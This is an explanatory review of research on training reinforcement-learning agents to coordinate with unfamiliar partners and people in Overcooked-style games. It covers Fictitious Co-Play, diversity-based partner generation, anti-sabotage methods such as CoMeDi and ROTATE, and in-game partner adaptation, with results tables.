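Strouse and colleagues' remedy, Fictitious Co-Play, keeps the partners apart while they learn and freezes them before the final agent meets them:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play for a billion steps each. They differ only in their random seeds and never play each other.
2. Save a copy of each agent every 10 million steps, and keep three: the untrained network, the copy whose score is closest to half the final score, and the fully trained agent.
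3. Freeze all 96 copies.
4. Train a new agent with one partner at a time, drawn uniformly from the 96 before every episode. Only the new agent learns.

The partners never learn together, so nothing pulls them towards a shared convention. The three copies of each partner come from the same training run, so including different skill levels requires no extra partner training. The new agent has a recurrent network, so it can use what its partner did earlier in the episode.

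In the left/right game, each self-play run is equally likely to end on either side. The chance that all runs end on the same side is 12.5% with 4 seeds and negligible with 32. A pool is more likely to miss rarer conventions. If one run in 20 ends in a given convention, a pool of 32 has a 19% chance of missing it.

Strouse and colleagues compared this agent with a self-play agent, a live population of 32, and an agent trained with a human model, as Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They tested each with three groups of partners it had not trained with: a human proxy, 60 self-play agents of varied skill and network design, and untrained agents. Fictitious Co-Play made the most deliveries with all three groups. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork research, still includes it as a standard way to generate teammates.

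### What seeds and checkpoints contribute

Strouse and colleagues then changed what the pool contained. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in an episode of 540 steps.

| Pool of partners | With human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained copies only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Standard, with varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
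| Fully trained copies only, with varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier copies, or checkpoints, cut deliveries with the human proxy by more than half. Removing them also shrank the pool from 96 policies to 32, but the smaller pool doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers kept all three checkpoints and used only 4 seeds, for 12 policies in total, the agent still made 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy. Deliveries rose to 10.2 with 16 seeds and 10.6 with 32, then levelled off, reaching 10.8 with 128.

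In this game, the learner gained more from training with 12 partners of mixed skill than with 32 experts. Going from 4 seeds to 32 added 2.2 deliveries, and adding the earlier checkpoints to the 32 seeds added 5.9. The two kinds of variety should prepare an agent for different things, because seeds can supply different conventions, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise, while checkpoints supply partners who are slow, make mistakes or barely help.

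A partner that acts almost at random rarely finishes a soup, so the learner must have done most of the work behind the 8.6 deliveries with untrained agents. Training with such partners teaches an agent to do both jobs when it can, which is useful with an unskilled person but is not the same as coordinating with one. The 8.6 is also less impressive because the training pool contained 32 untrained agents, so the learner had already practised with this kind of partner.

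### A study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues next recruited 114 people online. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with a different type of agent each time. People earned 10 cents for every soup served, and after every two games they said which of the two partners they preferred.

The table gives t-statistics for Fictitious Co-Play's advantage over each alternative. A t-statistic measures a difference relative to the noise in the data, and values above about 2 are usually called significant.

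| Alternative | Difference in deliveries | Difference in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| Live population | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Trained with a human model | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play with fully trained copies only | 14.4 | 3.0 |

The results for deliveries are very strong. People's preferences show the same pattern less clearly, and the preference over the human-model agent is only just significant (p = 0.047). People also preferred the human-model agent to the live-population agent, although teams with either made about the same number of deliveries, so a good score doesn't guarantee that people will like a partner.

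Human data may still be useful despite Fictitious Co-Play's success. The human-model agent trained with a single human model, which was built from about a third less data than Carroll and colleagues had collected. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

People often stood still, which self-play partners rarely do. They also divided their work fairly evenly between the two pots, as did the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which used its preferred pot about 55% of the time. All the other agents strongly favoured one pot. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, probably because it got stuck behind people less often. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to move around a person, while others got "stuck" until the person moved.

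It is less clear that independent seeds caused the improvement over the live population. Fictitious Co-Play's partners also stopped learning before the final agent met them, and they included unskilled checkpoints. Comparing the live population directly with the pool of fully trained copies would remove the difference in skill, but the researchers don't report that comparison. The pool of fully trained copies lost to the standard version with the largest t-statistic in the table, even though that comparison used fewer games than the others. Statistics from separate analyses aren't strictly comparable, but this suggests that training with independent seeds and no unskilled checkpoints may have worked no better with people than training with a live population.

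The live population's results are also less certain than they appear, because all five of its test agents came from one population, while the other methods had five separate training runs. If that population had converged on one convention, testing all five agents would reveal little more than testing one.

### Unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions

An agent can fail with a stranger even when their conventions don't conflict. In self-play, it sees only the situations it and its copy create. A partner who moves slightly differently, or acts slightly earlier or later, may lead the agent into a situation it never learned to handle. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains most of the difficulty of cooperating with strangers in the original Overcooked.

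They illustrate the problem with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, and Bob sees which numbered bulb lights up and guesses the animal. If Alice presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. An even number means a cat whichever button Alice presses, so the players don't need to agree on a convention beforehand. But if Alice always presses button 3 in training, Bob sees only bulbs 6 and 7 and never learns what the others mean.

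Ten pairs trained by self-play. Each pair did well together, but players from different pairs failed when matched with each other. A player in the Bob role who had trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random was right with every partner. Poor cross-play therefore does not prove that conventions are incompatible.

To test this explanation in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten by self-play from unfamiliar starting positions. For the second group, they first let the agents play each other and saved every tenth state of those games. Each training episode then started from a randomly chosen saved state. They refreshed the saved states ten times during training. Both groups trained for the same number of steps, and all agents learned only while playing with copies of themselves.

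The table shows the average scores, along with the same proportional loss as for laser tag.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner / stranger | Loss | Unfamiliar starts: own partner / stranger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 1% | 259 / 255 | 2% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0% | 277 / 276 | 0% |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 55% | 269 / 198 | 26% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 31% | 200 / 193 | 4% |
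| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 64% | 184 / 140 | 24% |

In two kitchens, agents trained by ordinary self-play lost almost nothing when paired with partners they had not trained with. But in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, unfamiliar starting states more than doubled the scores with such partners, and no pair failed completely. These agents had no memory, so they could not have improved by using a partner's earlier moves to infer what kind of partner it was.

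Gessler and colleagues' method nearly closes the gap in only one of the three kitchens where it was large, Forced Coordination, though they say it does so in all the kitchens. In the other two, which are loops that the chefs can go round in either direction, a loss of about a quarter remains. Incompatible conventions may explain some of this loss. In Coordination Ring, differences in skill probably explain another part, since some agents found a faster way of working and scored about 300 with copies of themselves.

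The experiment also separates unfamiliar states from conventions less cleanly than the guessing game does. The saved states came from games among the same ten agents that the researchers later tested together, so each agent had practised in situations created by its future partners. Some of those situations would reflect a partner's convention. An agent that starts with both chefs halfway round the loop in the opposite direction to its usual one has to learn to carry on from there, which could weaken its preference for its usual direction.

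Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for their results and thought it unlikely. Part of their evidence came from a planner that recalculates the best joint plan at every step, so no state is unfamiliar to it. In the two kitchens where they could run it, the planner still did much worse with the human proxy than with itself, and it improved when they gave it the proxy's actual policy. Much of its poor performance seemed to arise because it assumed people would move as efficiently as it did. An agent can therefore do worse because it misjudges its partner's skill, even when it can handle every state and follows no arbitrary convention.

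### What the critique leaves standing

Gessler and colleagues' result changes the likely reason why the 114 people in the study delivered more soups with Fictitious Co-Play, but not the finding itself. Untrained and half-trained partners wander about, block the way and put things in odd places, leading the learner into many states that experts would never produce. This would explain why the earlier checkpoints mattered so much and why a few seeds were nearly enough. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence that the agent learned to recognise and follow different conventions.

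The original kitchens give partners few conventions to disagree about. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that all five use only onions and have a single recipe, so an agent can be uncertain only about where its partner will go. Gessler and colleagues add that the game can still be a hard test when partners vary more in skill and strategy than agents trained by the same method do.

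If unfamiliar states are the main problem, a self-play agent should do better with strangers after practising in many different kitchens, even if it has only played with a copy of itself. Jha and colleagues tested this by training an agent in randomly generated kitchens, excluding the original five. In cross-play on those five, it scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents trained on them. It also scored higher when paired with human players in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit (80 participants, p < 0.001), where it had the fewest collisions.

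The highest scores with human partners in that study came from another form of self-play, in which the partner acts partly at random and the agent learns to predict the partner's actions. Neither method uses a population, and both results support the idea that an agent can gain much of the benefit of varied partners from varied situations.

Varied situations don't always prevent conventions, however. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* includes a foraging task in which two agents earn a reward only if they both go to the same one of two goals, much as in the left/right game. Self-play agents that had trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions, but their scores fell with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as an agent that had also trained with a frozen population.

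The same researchers found conflicting habits in Overcooked, even among partners that had trained in many kitchens. In one situation in Counter Circuit, some preferred to move left and others to go up to the pot. The agent trained with this population did better with 73 people than both Fictitious Co-Play and self-play in many kitchens. Part of its advantage may come from an extra network that predicts the next state of the game, since removing it clearly lowered the agent's cross-play scores. Even so, the foraging result is good evidence that partner variety can add something that varied surroundings do not.

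### When partners have more to disagree about

Gessler and colleagues also designed six kitchens in which familiarity with more states should not be enough. The recipe changes, only one chef can see which soup to make, and serving the wrong one loses 20 points. In Grounded Coordination, the chef who knows the recipe can press a button to reveal it, for a penalty. In Test-Time Protocol, the chefs learn only whether each delivery was correct and have to work out a code from that. In Demo Cook, the chef who can't see the recipe has to infer it from the ingredients its partner uses.

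The table gives average scores with agents from other training runs. Other-play, the fourth method, swaps the ingredients' labels at random for each player during training, so the players can't base a code on those labels.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Unfamiliar starts | Other-play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
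| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Unfamiliar starts helped in five of the six kitchens, but usually not enough. Self-play agents typically scored between 145 and 195 with the partners they had trained with, often by using a private convention such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. The convention failed with partners they hadn't trained with, and some agents stopped working or kept serving the wrong soup.

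Fictitious Co-Play did best in four kitchens and worst in the other two. Its best score, 46, is little more than the value of two correct soups. Scores varied so much between pairs that the ranking is uncertain, and the pool had only 8 seeds instead of 32. The agents also scored poorly with their own copies, which suggests that they had not learned the task very well. Re-sampling frozen partners therefore doesn't automatically solve a harder coordination problem, but it is unclear from these results how well a larger pool would do.

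More seeds help only if the runs reach different solutions. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained Fictitious Co-Play in a kitchen with two recipes, one using three onions and the other three tomatoes. The tomatoes were farther away, so tomato soup took longer to make, and every policy in the pool learned to make only onion soup.

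The final agent had therefore never worked with a partner who made tomato soup. When a person started filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent added onions and produced a worthless mixture. More seeds would probably have produced more onion cooks, and the earlier checkpoints would mostly have been less skilled versions of them. To put a competent tomato cook in the pool, training has to reward something other than the quickest soup, such as differences in behavior between partners.

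## Building a population that differs in useful ways

To get a wider range of partners than Fictitious Co-Play provides, researchers reward partners during training for differing from one another. The benefit to the learner depends on how researchers measure difference, because two partners can behave very differently and still require the same response.

### Actions, trajectories and best responses

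Partners can differ in the actions they would choose in the same situation. Measures of this difference compare the partners' action probabilities state by state. Two cooks who would react differently to a blocked corridor differ in this sense, even if nobody ever blocks it.

Agents can also differ in their trajectories, the full sequences of states and actions in an episode. For example, two cooks who carry onions to the same pot by different routes produce different trajectories.

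Finally, they can differ in their best responses, so a teammate has to play differently with each to get the highest score. For example, adding an onion to the pot helps an onion cook but spoils a tomato cook's soup.

*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the distinction with a game in which a learner and a partner score only if they go to the same landmark, A or B. If every partner in the pool goes to A by a different path, their actions and trajectories vary widely, but the best response to all of them is to go to A. Training with a second of these partners therefore teaches the learner nothing new, and the learner fails when a new partner goes to B.

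Rahman and colleagues call such differences superficial. A pool holds a limited number of partners, so each superficially different one takes the place of a partner that could have taught the learner something. In larger games, superficial differences may still provide useful practice. Gessler and colleagues traced many failures in Overcooked to unfamiliar states, and partners that take unusual routes lead the learner into more of them.

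### Maximum-entropy populations

Zhao and colleagues reward differences in actions. Their method uses entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is zero for a policy that always picks the same action and highest for one that picks every action equally often. Let π̄(a | s) be the probability of action a in state s, averaged over all members of the population. Each member trains by self-play with the reward

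R(s, a) − α ln π̄(a | s),

where R is the game's own reward and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is larger for actions that the population rarely takes. If four of five agents always go left in some state and the fifth always goes right, going left earns a bonus of 0.22α and going right earns 1.61α.

The entropy of π̄ is a substitute for a more direct measure, which adds the members' average entropy to the average difference between all pairs of members. The direct measure needs n² comparisons for n agents and has no upper limit, which can make training unstable. The entropy of π̄ needs only n calculations, and Zhao and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the direct measure.

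However, it cannot distinguish specialists from agents that act at random. In the left/right game, π̄ is 50% for each side whether the population consists of an always-left agent and an always-right agent or two agents that toss coins. Only the game's reward differs, since specialists score 1 with their own copies while coin-tossers average 0.5. The result therefore depends on α.

An α of 0.04 or more was too large in Overcooked's Counter Circuit kitchen. The population's entropy rose from 0.99 without the bonus to 1.79, the maximum for the game's six actions (ln 6), which means that the population as a whole was choosing its actions uniformly at random. For the final agents, the researchers set α to 0.01 in every kitchen but one. In Coordination Ring, this setting gave an entropy of 0.84, slightly less than the 0.88 without the bonus, so it is unclear whether the bonus made that population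 more diverse.

The final agent trains with 15 frozen partners, three checkpoints from each of five agents. It uses the rank-based sampling described earlier with β = 3, so the hardest partner appears in 23% of games and one of the three hardest appears in 58%. Because the ranking depends only on returns, an untrained checkpoint may rank as harder than a skilled partner with an unfamiliar convention.

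When paired with the human proxy, this agent outscored Fictitious Co-Play in all five kitchens, using a population half the size. When paired with real people, it did about as well on average as two people playing together. Removing either the bonus or the rank-based sampling lowered its scores with the proxy.

### How close a partner has to be

The guarantee that Zhao and colleagues prove for new partners rests on a strict measure of similarity. They call two policies ε-close if, in every state, the probabilities they give to each action differ by a proportion of less than ε. If some member of the population is ε-close to the newcomer, C is the agent's lowest score with any member and the game lasts T steps, then

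score with the newcomer > C × (1 − ε)^T.

The exponent arises because the probability of any particular game is a product that includes the partner's action probability at each step. Each of these probabilities can fall to no less than 1 − ε times its original value.

An Overcooked game in the study lasts 400 steps. Over that many steps, the newcomer's score is guaranteed to be at least 67% of C if ε is 0.1%, but only 1.8% of C if ε is 1%. A person is unlikely to match a trained network to within 1% in every state, and the condition fails completely if the person ever does something the network never does. The bound therefore provides no useful minimum score for games with people.

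### Trajectory diversity

TrajeDi (Lupu et al., 2021) rewards differences between whole trajectories, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the population's pooled trajectories minus the average entropy of each member's own. As *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) explains, the first term favours covering many trajectories and the second discourages overlap between members. This solves the problem of the two coin-tossers in the left/right game, who get ln 2 − ln 2, or zero, while the two specialists get ln 2 − 0, or 0.69.

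TrajeDi trains n partners and a best-response agent, BR, at the same time. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) gives the full objective, which training maximizes:

J(BR) + α JSD(π₁, …, πₙ) + Σᵢ [ J(BR, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ) ].

Here J with a single policy is that policy's self-play score, and JSD is the divergence, whose discount setting makes it resemble either action diversity or trajectory diversity. Each partner has to play well with a copy of itself and differently from the others, while BR learns to play with all of them.

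TrajeDi still rewards superficial differences, because two routes to the same landmark are different trajectories. Methods that compare actions have the same weakness. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes a game in which two players each make a series of left/right choices without seeing the other's. Many policies, all compatible with each other, lead to one prize, and only one policy leads to a second prize. Rewarding differences in action probabilities typically produced partners who all went for the first prize, because there were more ways to reach it. Rewarding a new partner for scoring badly with the existing one consistently led it to find the second prize.

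### Best-response diversity

BRDiv, the method that Rahman and colleagues propose, measures difference by its effect on the score. It trains a best-response agent for each partner and arranges the scores in a matrix, where Cᵢⱼ is the score of partner i with the best response to partner j. Training maximizes

Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ [ (Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ) ].

The first sum rewards partners for doing well with their own best responses, and the second rewards them for doing badly with everyone else's. For pairs of partners in the landmark game, where success scores 1 and failure 0, the two measures give:

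| Partners | Jensen–Shannon divergence | BRDiv |
|---|---|---|
| Both go to A by the same path | 0 | 2 |
| Both go to A by different paths | 0.69 | 2 |
| One goes to A, the other to B | 0.69 | 6 |

The divergence treats a different path as equivalent to a different destination. BRDiv ignores the path and responds only to the destination.

Rahman and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid in which two players score by meeting in a corner. BRDiv produced a pool with a partner for each of the four corners, while one comparison method produced several partners who went to the same corner. Across pools from all the methods, the learner tended to score higher with hand-written partners when the pool's BRDiv value was higher. The correlation was 0.77 in this game and 0.80 in Level-Based Foraging, where two players must both stand next to an object to collect it.

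The advantage did not extend to weak partners. Learners trained with BRDiv partners scored lower than those from the comparison methods in a cooking game where many of the hand-written partners could handle only part of the job. Each BRDiv partner has to do well with its own best response, so the pool includes few partners that are bad at the game.

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) defines a minimum coverage set as the smallest set of policies that includes a best response to every possible teammate. In the left/right game, this set has only two members despite the infinitely many possible teammates, because going left is best with anyone who usually goes left and going right is best with everyone else. In the ten-lever game, the set has ten members, including the one that pulls the 0.9 lever. The paper's method, L-BRDiv, tries to find this set, along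 with a partner for each member to which that member is the best response. It turns the requirements on the matrix into constraints and adjusts their weights automatically. L-BRDiv found more members of the set than earlier methods and produced more robust agents.

A low off-diagonal score doesn't always mean that two partners need different responses. *JaxAHT* points out that two partners can behave much alike and still have separate best responses, because each response is so brittle that it fails when the partner changes slightly. This is another instance of the problem of unfamiliar states. Methods that minimize cross-play may therefore treat a poorly trained best response as evidence of a new convention.

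### Partners with hidden preferences

All of these methods still require partners to do well by the game's own reward, which may rule out things that people like to do. Yu and colleagues, whose onion-only pool could not help a tomato cook, give each training partner a reward of its own. In each training pair, one agent maximizes the game's reward and the other maximizes a hidden reward that its partner cannot see. The hidden reward is a weighted sum of events:

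w₁ × (tomatoes picked up) + w₂ × (onions picked up) + w₃ × (soups delivered) + …

The researchers draw the weights at random and train a pair for each draw. A large weight on tomatoes, for example, can produce a partner that cooks tomatoes competently. Many draws lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers keep only the partners whose event counts differ most.

Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward makes it part of an equilibrium. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because every policy maximizes a hidden reward that is always zero. The method's usefulness therefore depends on which events the designers include in the reward and how they choose the weights. Sarkar and colleagues object that specifying such rewards may be impractical in complex games. The proof also covers only partners with fixed policies, so it doesn't cover people who adapt to their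 teammates.

Even so, the final agent scored higher than the comparison methods when playing with people, who also rated it the most helpful. Its advantage was greater with scripted partners that had strong preferences. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* combines a similar idea with TrajeDi. It trains a separate population for each of several versions of the game's intermediate rewards. The final agent then takes the action that most of the resulting best-response agents choose.

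### Learning to fail with outsiders

Rewarding partners for scoring low in cross-play can teach them to recognise outsiders and then play badly on purpose. Sarkar and colleagues call the recognition signal a handshake. In Overcooked, for example, a chef could put a plate in an odd place and stop cooperating if its partner doesn't pick it up, as a copy of the same agent would.

The ten-round left/right game shows why training would favour this. Suppose the pool already contains one partner that always plays left and one that always plays right. Training rewards a new partner for scoring 10 with its own copy and as little as possible with whichever existing partner it scores higher with. Any new partner that follows a fixed sequence of moves must match one of the existing partners in at least five rounds.

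A saboteur can do better on this measure. It goes right in the first round. If its partner also went right, it goes left in the other nine rounds; otherwise it tosses a coin in each of them. It scores 10 with its own copy, 1 with the always-right partner, and 4.5 on average with the always-left partner. Its highest cross-play score is therefore 4.5, lower than that of any fixed sequence.

The saboteur is nearly useless for training. After a wrong opening, every reply earns the same half point per round on average, so the learner gets no information about what to do. Sarkar and colleagues show formally what has gone wrong. Suppose we judge a pool by how well its most compatible member does with each real partner. Adding a convention improves this by at least

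p × (score with its own copy − highest score with any earlier convention),

where p is the probability that a real partner follows the new convention. Minimizing cross-play increases the gap but ignores p, and hardly any real partner would behave like the saboteur.

Their method, CoMeDi, adds a kind of episode called mixed-play. Up to a randomly chosen step, the players' actions come from a random mixture of self-play and cross-play, and training ignores this part. From then on, each player is paired with its own copy, and its score counts. The saboteur can now find itself with its own copy after a mismatched opening, where tossing coins earns 4.5 points from nine rounds and agreeing on a side would earn 9. For each new convention πₙ, CoMeDi minimizes

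−J(πₙ, πₙ) + α J(πₙ, π*) − β J_M(πₙ, π*),

where π* is the most compatible earlier convention and J_M is the mixed-play score.

The researchers tested different values of β in a game where two players stand on a line of five spaces. Both must move at every step. They score by landing on the same space, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first convention favored the right, so a useful second one should work with a partner who favors the left.

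| β | Score with own copy | Score with first convention | Cross-play games where a player steps off | Score with left-leaning partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

Without mixed-play, the second convention had the lowest cross-play score and was the worst match for the left-leaning partner. With β = 1, it repeated the first convention in 24% of games. The most different partner was therefore not the most useful, and β needs tuning.

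CoMeDi also did well with people. In a 25-participant study in Coordination Ring, its agent averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for a version without mixed-play, 2.08 for self-play, and 3.25 for an expert human partner. The versions with and without mixed-play differed only in β, so the gap between them is good evidence that preventing sabotage matters in practice.

In Hanabi, saboteurs end the game early by playing cards that don't fit. ADVERSITY, another remedy, discourages this by reinterpreting an agent's observations as though they came from a self-play game. According to Sarkar and colleagues, this works only in games with hidden information, which Overcooked lacks.

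*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example where both CoMeDi and ADVERSITY fail. The players move only once, so they cannot recognise an outsider, but a pair can still accept a lower score together to make its score with outsiders even lower. The paper therefore allows only rational partners, those whose policy is a best response to some other policy.

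### Creating partners where the learner is weak

The methods described so far usually finish the pool before the final agent starts training, so they cannot take account of what that agent finds difficult. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, create new partners throughout training:

1. Freeze the learner, and train a new partner, along with a best response to it, to expose the learner's weaknesses.
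2. Add the new partner to a pool that keeps all the earlier ones.
3. Freeze the partners, and train the learner with partners drawn uniformly from the pool.

AlphaStar's exploiters did a similar job for opponents. A teammate can make the learner score badly just by doing nothing, however, so ROTATE looks for high cooperative regret:

regret = score of the partner with its best response − score of the partner with the learner.

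Ranking partners by regret, unlike ranking them by returns, separates useless partners from skilled ones with unfamiliar conventions. A partner who does nothing useful with anyone has zero regret, while a skilled partner with an unfamiliar convention has high regret because someone else could do much better with that partner.

It doesn't rule out sabotage, though. Suppose the learner in the ten-round game already copies its partner's last move, so its regret with an always-left or always-right partner is only 0.5. With the coin-tossing saboteur, it scores 9 if it opens on the right and averages 4.5 if it opens on the left, for an average of 6.75 and a regret of 3.25. Because this regret is higher, the saboteur looks like the learner's greatest weakness once it can handle honest partners.

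Requiring the saboteur to be competent from the start of the game would not help, because it scores a perfect 10 with its best response. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure regret and competence from states in the middle of games. After a wrong opening, no partner could average more than 4.5 with the saboteur, and the learner gets the same 4.5, so the regret there is zero. An honest partner would allow up to 9. The full objective is

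2 × average regret + λ₁ × V(learner's states) + λ₂ × V(best response's states),

where V is the highest average score that any partner could get from states that come up with the learner or with the best response. Half of the regret average comes from each group of states. With a total weight λ₁ + λ₂ of 2, Wang and colleagues prove that the new partner's competence is at least halfway between the worst score possible with the current learner and the best score attainable. With a total weight of 6, it is at least three quarters of the way.

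Sabotage can be defined by the training objective rather than the behaviour. A robot chef that stops whenever someone comes too close may have been rewarded for safety or for lowering the learner's score. The behaviour is the same, but only the second objective encourages sabotage.

In a small game with a sabotage action, partners trained only for regret from the start of the game chose that action almost every time in more than a third of the 341 possible states. ROTATE's partners almost never chose it. Across Level-Based Foraging and the five Overcooked kitchens, each with 9 to 13 held-out partners, ROTATE had the highest average score in every task except Asymmetric Advantages. Training without the pool of earlier partners lowered scores in every task except that kitchen, where each chef can finish soups alone.

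### When more difference stops helping

Wang and colleagues found that how cooperative training partners should be depends on the game. In Counter Circuit, moderate competence weights worked best, so partners who were too cooperative made poor practice, as did those who weren't cooperative enough. In Level-Based Foraging, the learner's scores with held-out partners kept improving as the weight increased.

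Training with incompetent partners can help in one game but not in another. The untrained checkpoints in Fictitious Co-Play helped, probably because the learner could make up for them by doing more itself, whereas after a failed handshake the learner's actions hardly matter. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that trains partners to minimize the learner's score. It did best in Asymmetric Advantages, but worst of the comparison methods in Forced Coordination and Level-Based Foraging, where nobody can score alone.

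Training a diverse pool also takes more compute than training the final agent. BRDiv's matrix for eight partners has 64 entries, 56 of them for cross-play, and ROTATE trains every new partner and its best response from scratch. For most tasks in its benchmark, *JaxAHT* allowed 195 million steps for methods that generate partners and 30 million for methods that only train the final agent. With equal budgets, older methods such as Fictitious Co-Play and TrajeDi were surprisingly competitive. Better software has made these experiments much faster, cutting a short BRDiv run from 44 minutes to under two on the same graphics card.

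Poor estimates of the best response are harder to fix. In the *JaxAHT* experiments, agents trained with many partners sometimes outscored an agent trained specifically for the partner being tested. If the supposed best response is too weak, the partner's regret looks too low, and training may skip a partner the learner needs. Wang and colleagues checked ROTATE's best responses and found some errors but no consistent bias.

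Partners can differ from each other in useful ways and still be unlike people. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (*ConventionPlay*, 2026) point out that the conventions common in a trained pool may not be the ones people prefer. They group partners into conventions by their cross-play scores, draw a convention at random and then draw a partner that follows it. In a pool of 31 onion cooks and one tomato cook, a uniform draw would pick the tomato cook in 3% of games, while this method would pick it in half. They also add partners that can adapt to some conventions but not others, so the learner has a reason to find out whether its partner could switch to a better one. When tested with partners that could follow several conventions, their agents did better than agents trained with existing methods.

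Sarkar and colleagues' study with people suggests that real partners follow some conventions much more often than others, whereas giving every convention the same weight assumes they are all equally likely. The study classified the situations that arose when 25 people played Coordination Ring with CoMeDi's agent by which of the agent's eight training conventions each one resembled. Of the situations that clearly matched a convention, half matched the first, which came from ordinary self-play, and a quarter matched the third. Three others almost never appeared, so equal weights would have devoted three eighths of training to conventions that these people hardly used.

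## Recognising and adapting to a partner during a game

A learner can respond to a varied population in two ways. It can learn one cautious policy that works tolerably well with nearly everyone, or it can work out during the game what kind of partner it has and adapt its play. Either can raise the average score with strangers, so a good average doesn't show which one the learner is doing. Gessler and colleagues' agents, for instance, had no memory and still played much better with strangers after practising from unfamiliar positions.

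### One routine for everyone or one for each opponent

In *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021) use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other in each of 13 rounds. If both swerve, each scores 1. If only one swerves, that driver scores 0 and the other scores 8. If neither swerves, both score −1. The opponent swerves only if the learner swerved in each of the last *k* rounds, where *k* is drawn at random from 1, 2 and 3.

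A cautious learner can use one sequence that works against all three opponents. It swerves four times and goes straight once, then swerves three times and goes straight once, and then repeats those last four moves. An adaptive learner swerves until the opponent also swerves, which reveals the opponent's rule. From then on, it swerves only as often as that rule requires before going straight.

| Opponent swerves after | Cautious sequence | Adaptive policy |
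|---|---|---|
| One swerve | 31 | 49 |
| Two in a row | 28 | 33 |
| Three in a row | 25 | 25 |
| Average | 28 | 35.7 |

No policy that ignores the opponent's moves can average more than 28. In general, the most that recognising partners can add is

Σₖ qₖ max over π of J(π, πₖ) − max over π of Σₖ qₖ J(π, πₖ),

where qₖ is the chance of drawing partner k. The first term is the average score when the learner plays the best response to each partner, and the second is the best average for a single policy that ignores what the partner does. In Chicken, the difference is 7.7 points. In a game like pathfind, it is close to zero, and a cautious policy is all the learner needs.

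Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PADiff* that reinforcement learning tends to collapse into one dominant behaviour because it maximizes a single expected return. The Chicken totals show that the objective doesn't require this, since the policy with the highest average switches behaviour, but training may still fail to find that policy. The *PADiff* method, which generates actions with a diffusion model, outscored existing ones by 35% on average. It also learns to predict teammates' goals, so the gain can't be attributed to more varied behaviour alone.

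### How an experiment can tell them apart

If a learner's scores rise over repeated games with one frozen partner, the learner is probably adapting. The partner must be frozen because otherwise its own improvement could explain the rise. If the scores stay flat, the learner may have recognised nothing about its partner, it may have recognised the partner within the first few moves, or the task may leave no room for improvement.

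Swapping the partner mid-game is a stricter test of adaptation, since an adaptive learner should do worse for a while and then recover. Researchers can also check whether the learner acts differently in the same situation after different experiences with its partner. Replacing its network with one that has no memory shows how much memory matters, but memory has uses besides adapting to a partner, such as keeping track of things out of sight.

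Another method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the partner's type from the learner's memory. A successful probe shows that the memory contains this information, but the policy may not use it.

### Recurrent memory and explicit partner models

The simplest way to let an agent recognise partners is to give it a recurrent network. The training objective does not explicitly require the network to remember facts about the partner, so it learns to remember them only if doing so increases reward.

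Zintgraf and colleagues compared this approach with an explicit partner model in Treasure Hunt, where two players carry coloured coins to matching banks. One type of partner collects only one colour, a second collects only another, and a third alternates. The learner should therefore learn which coins its partner will leave. A policy that could not adapt scored 1.3, a recurrent agent scored 7.7, and their method, MeLIBA, scored 10.1.

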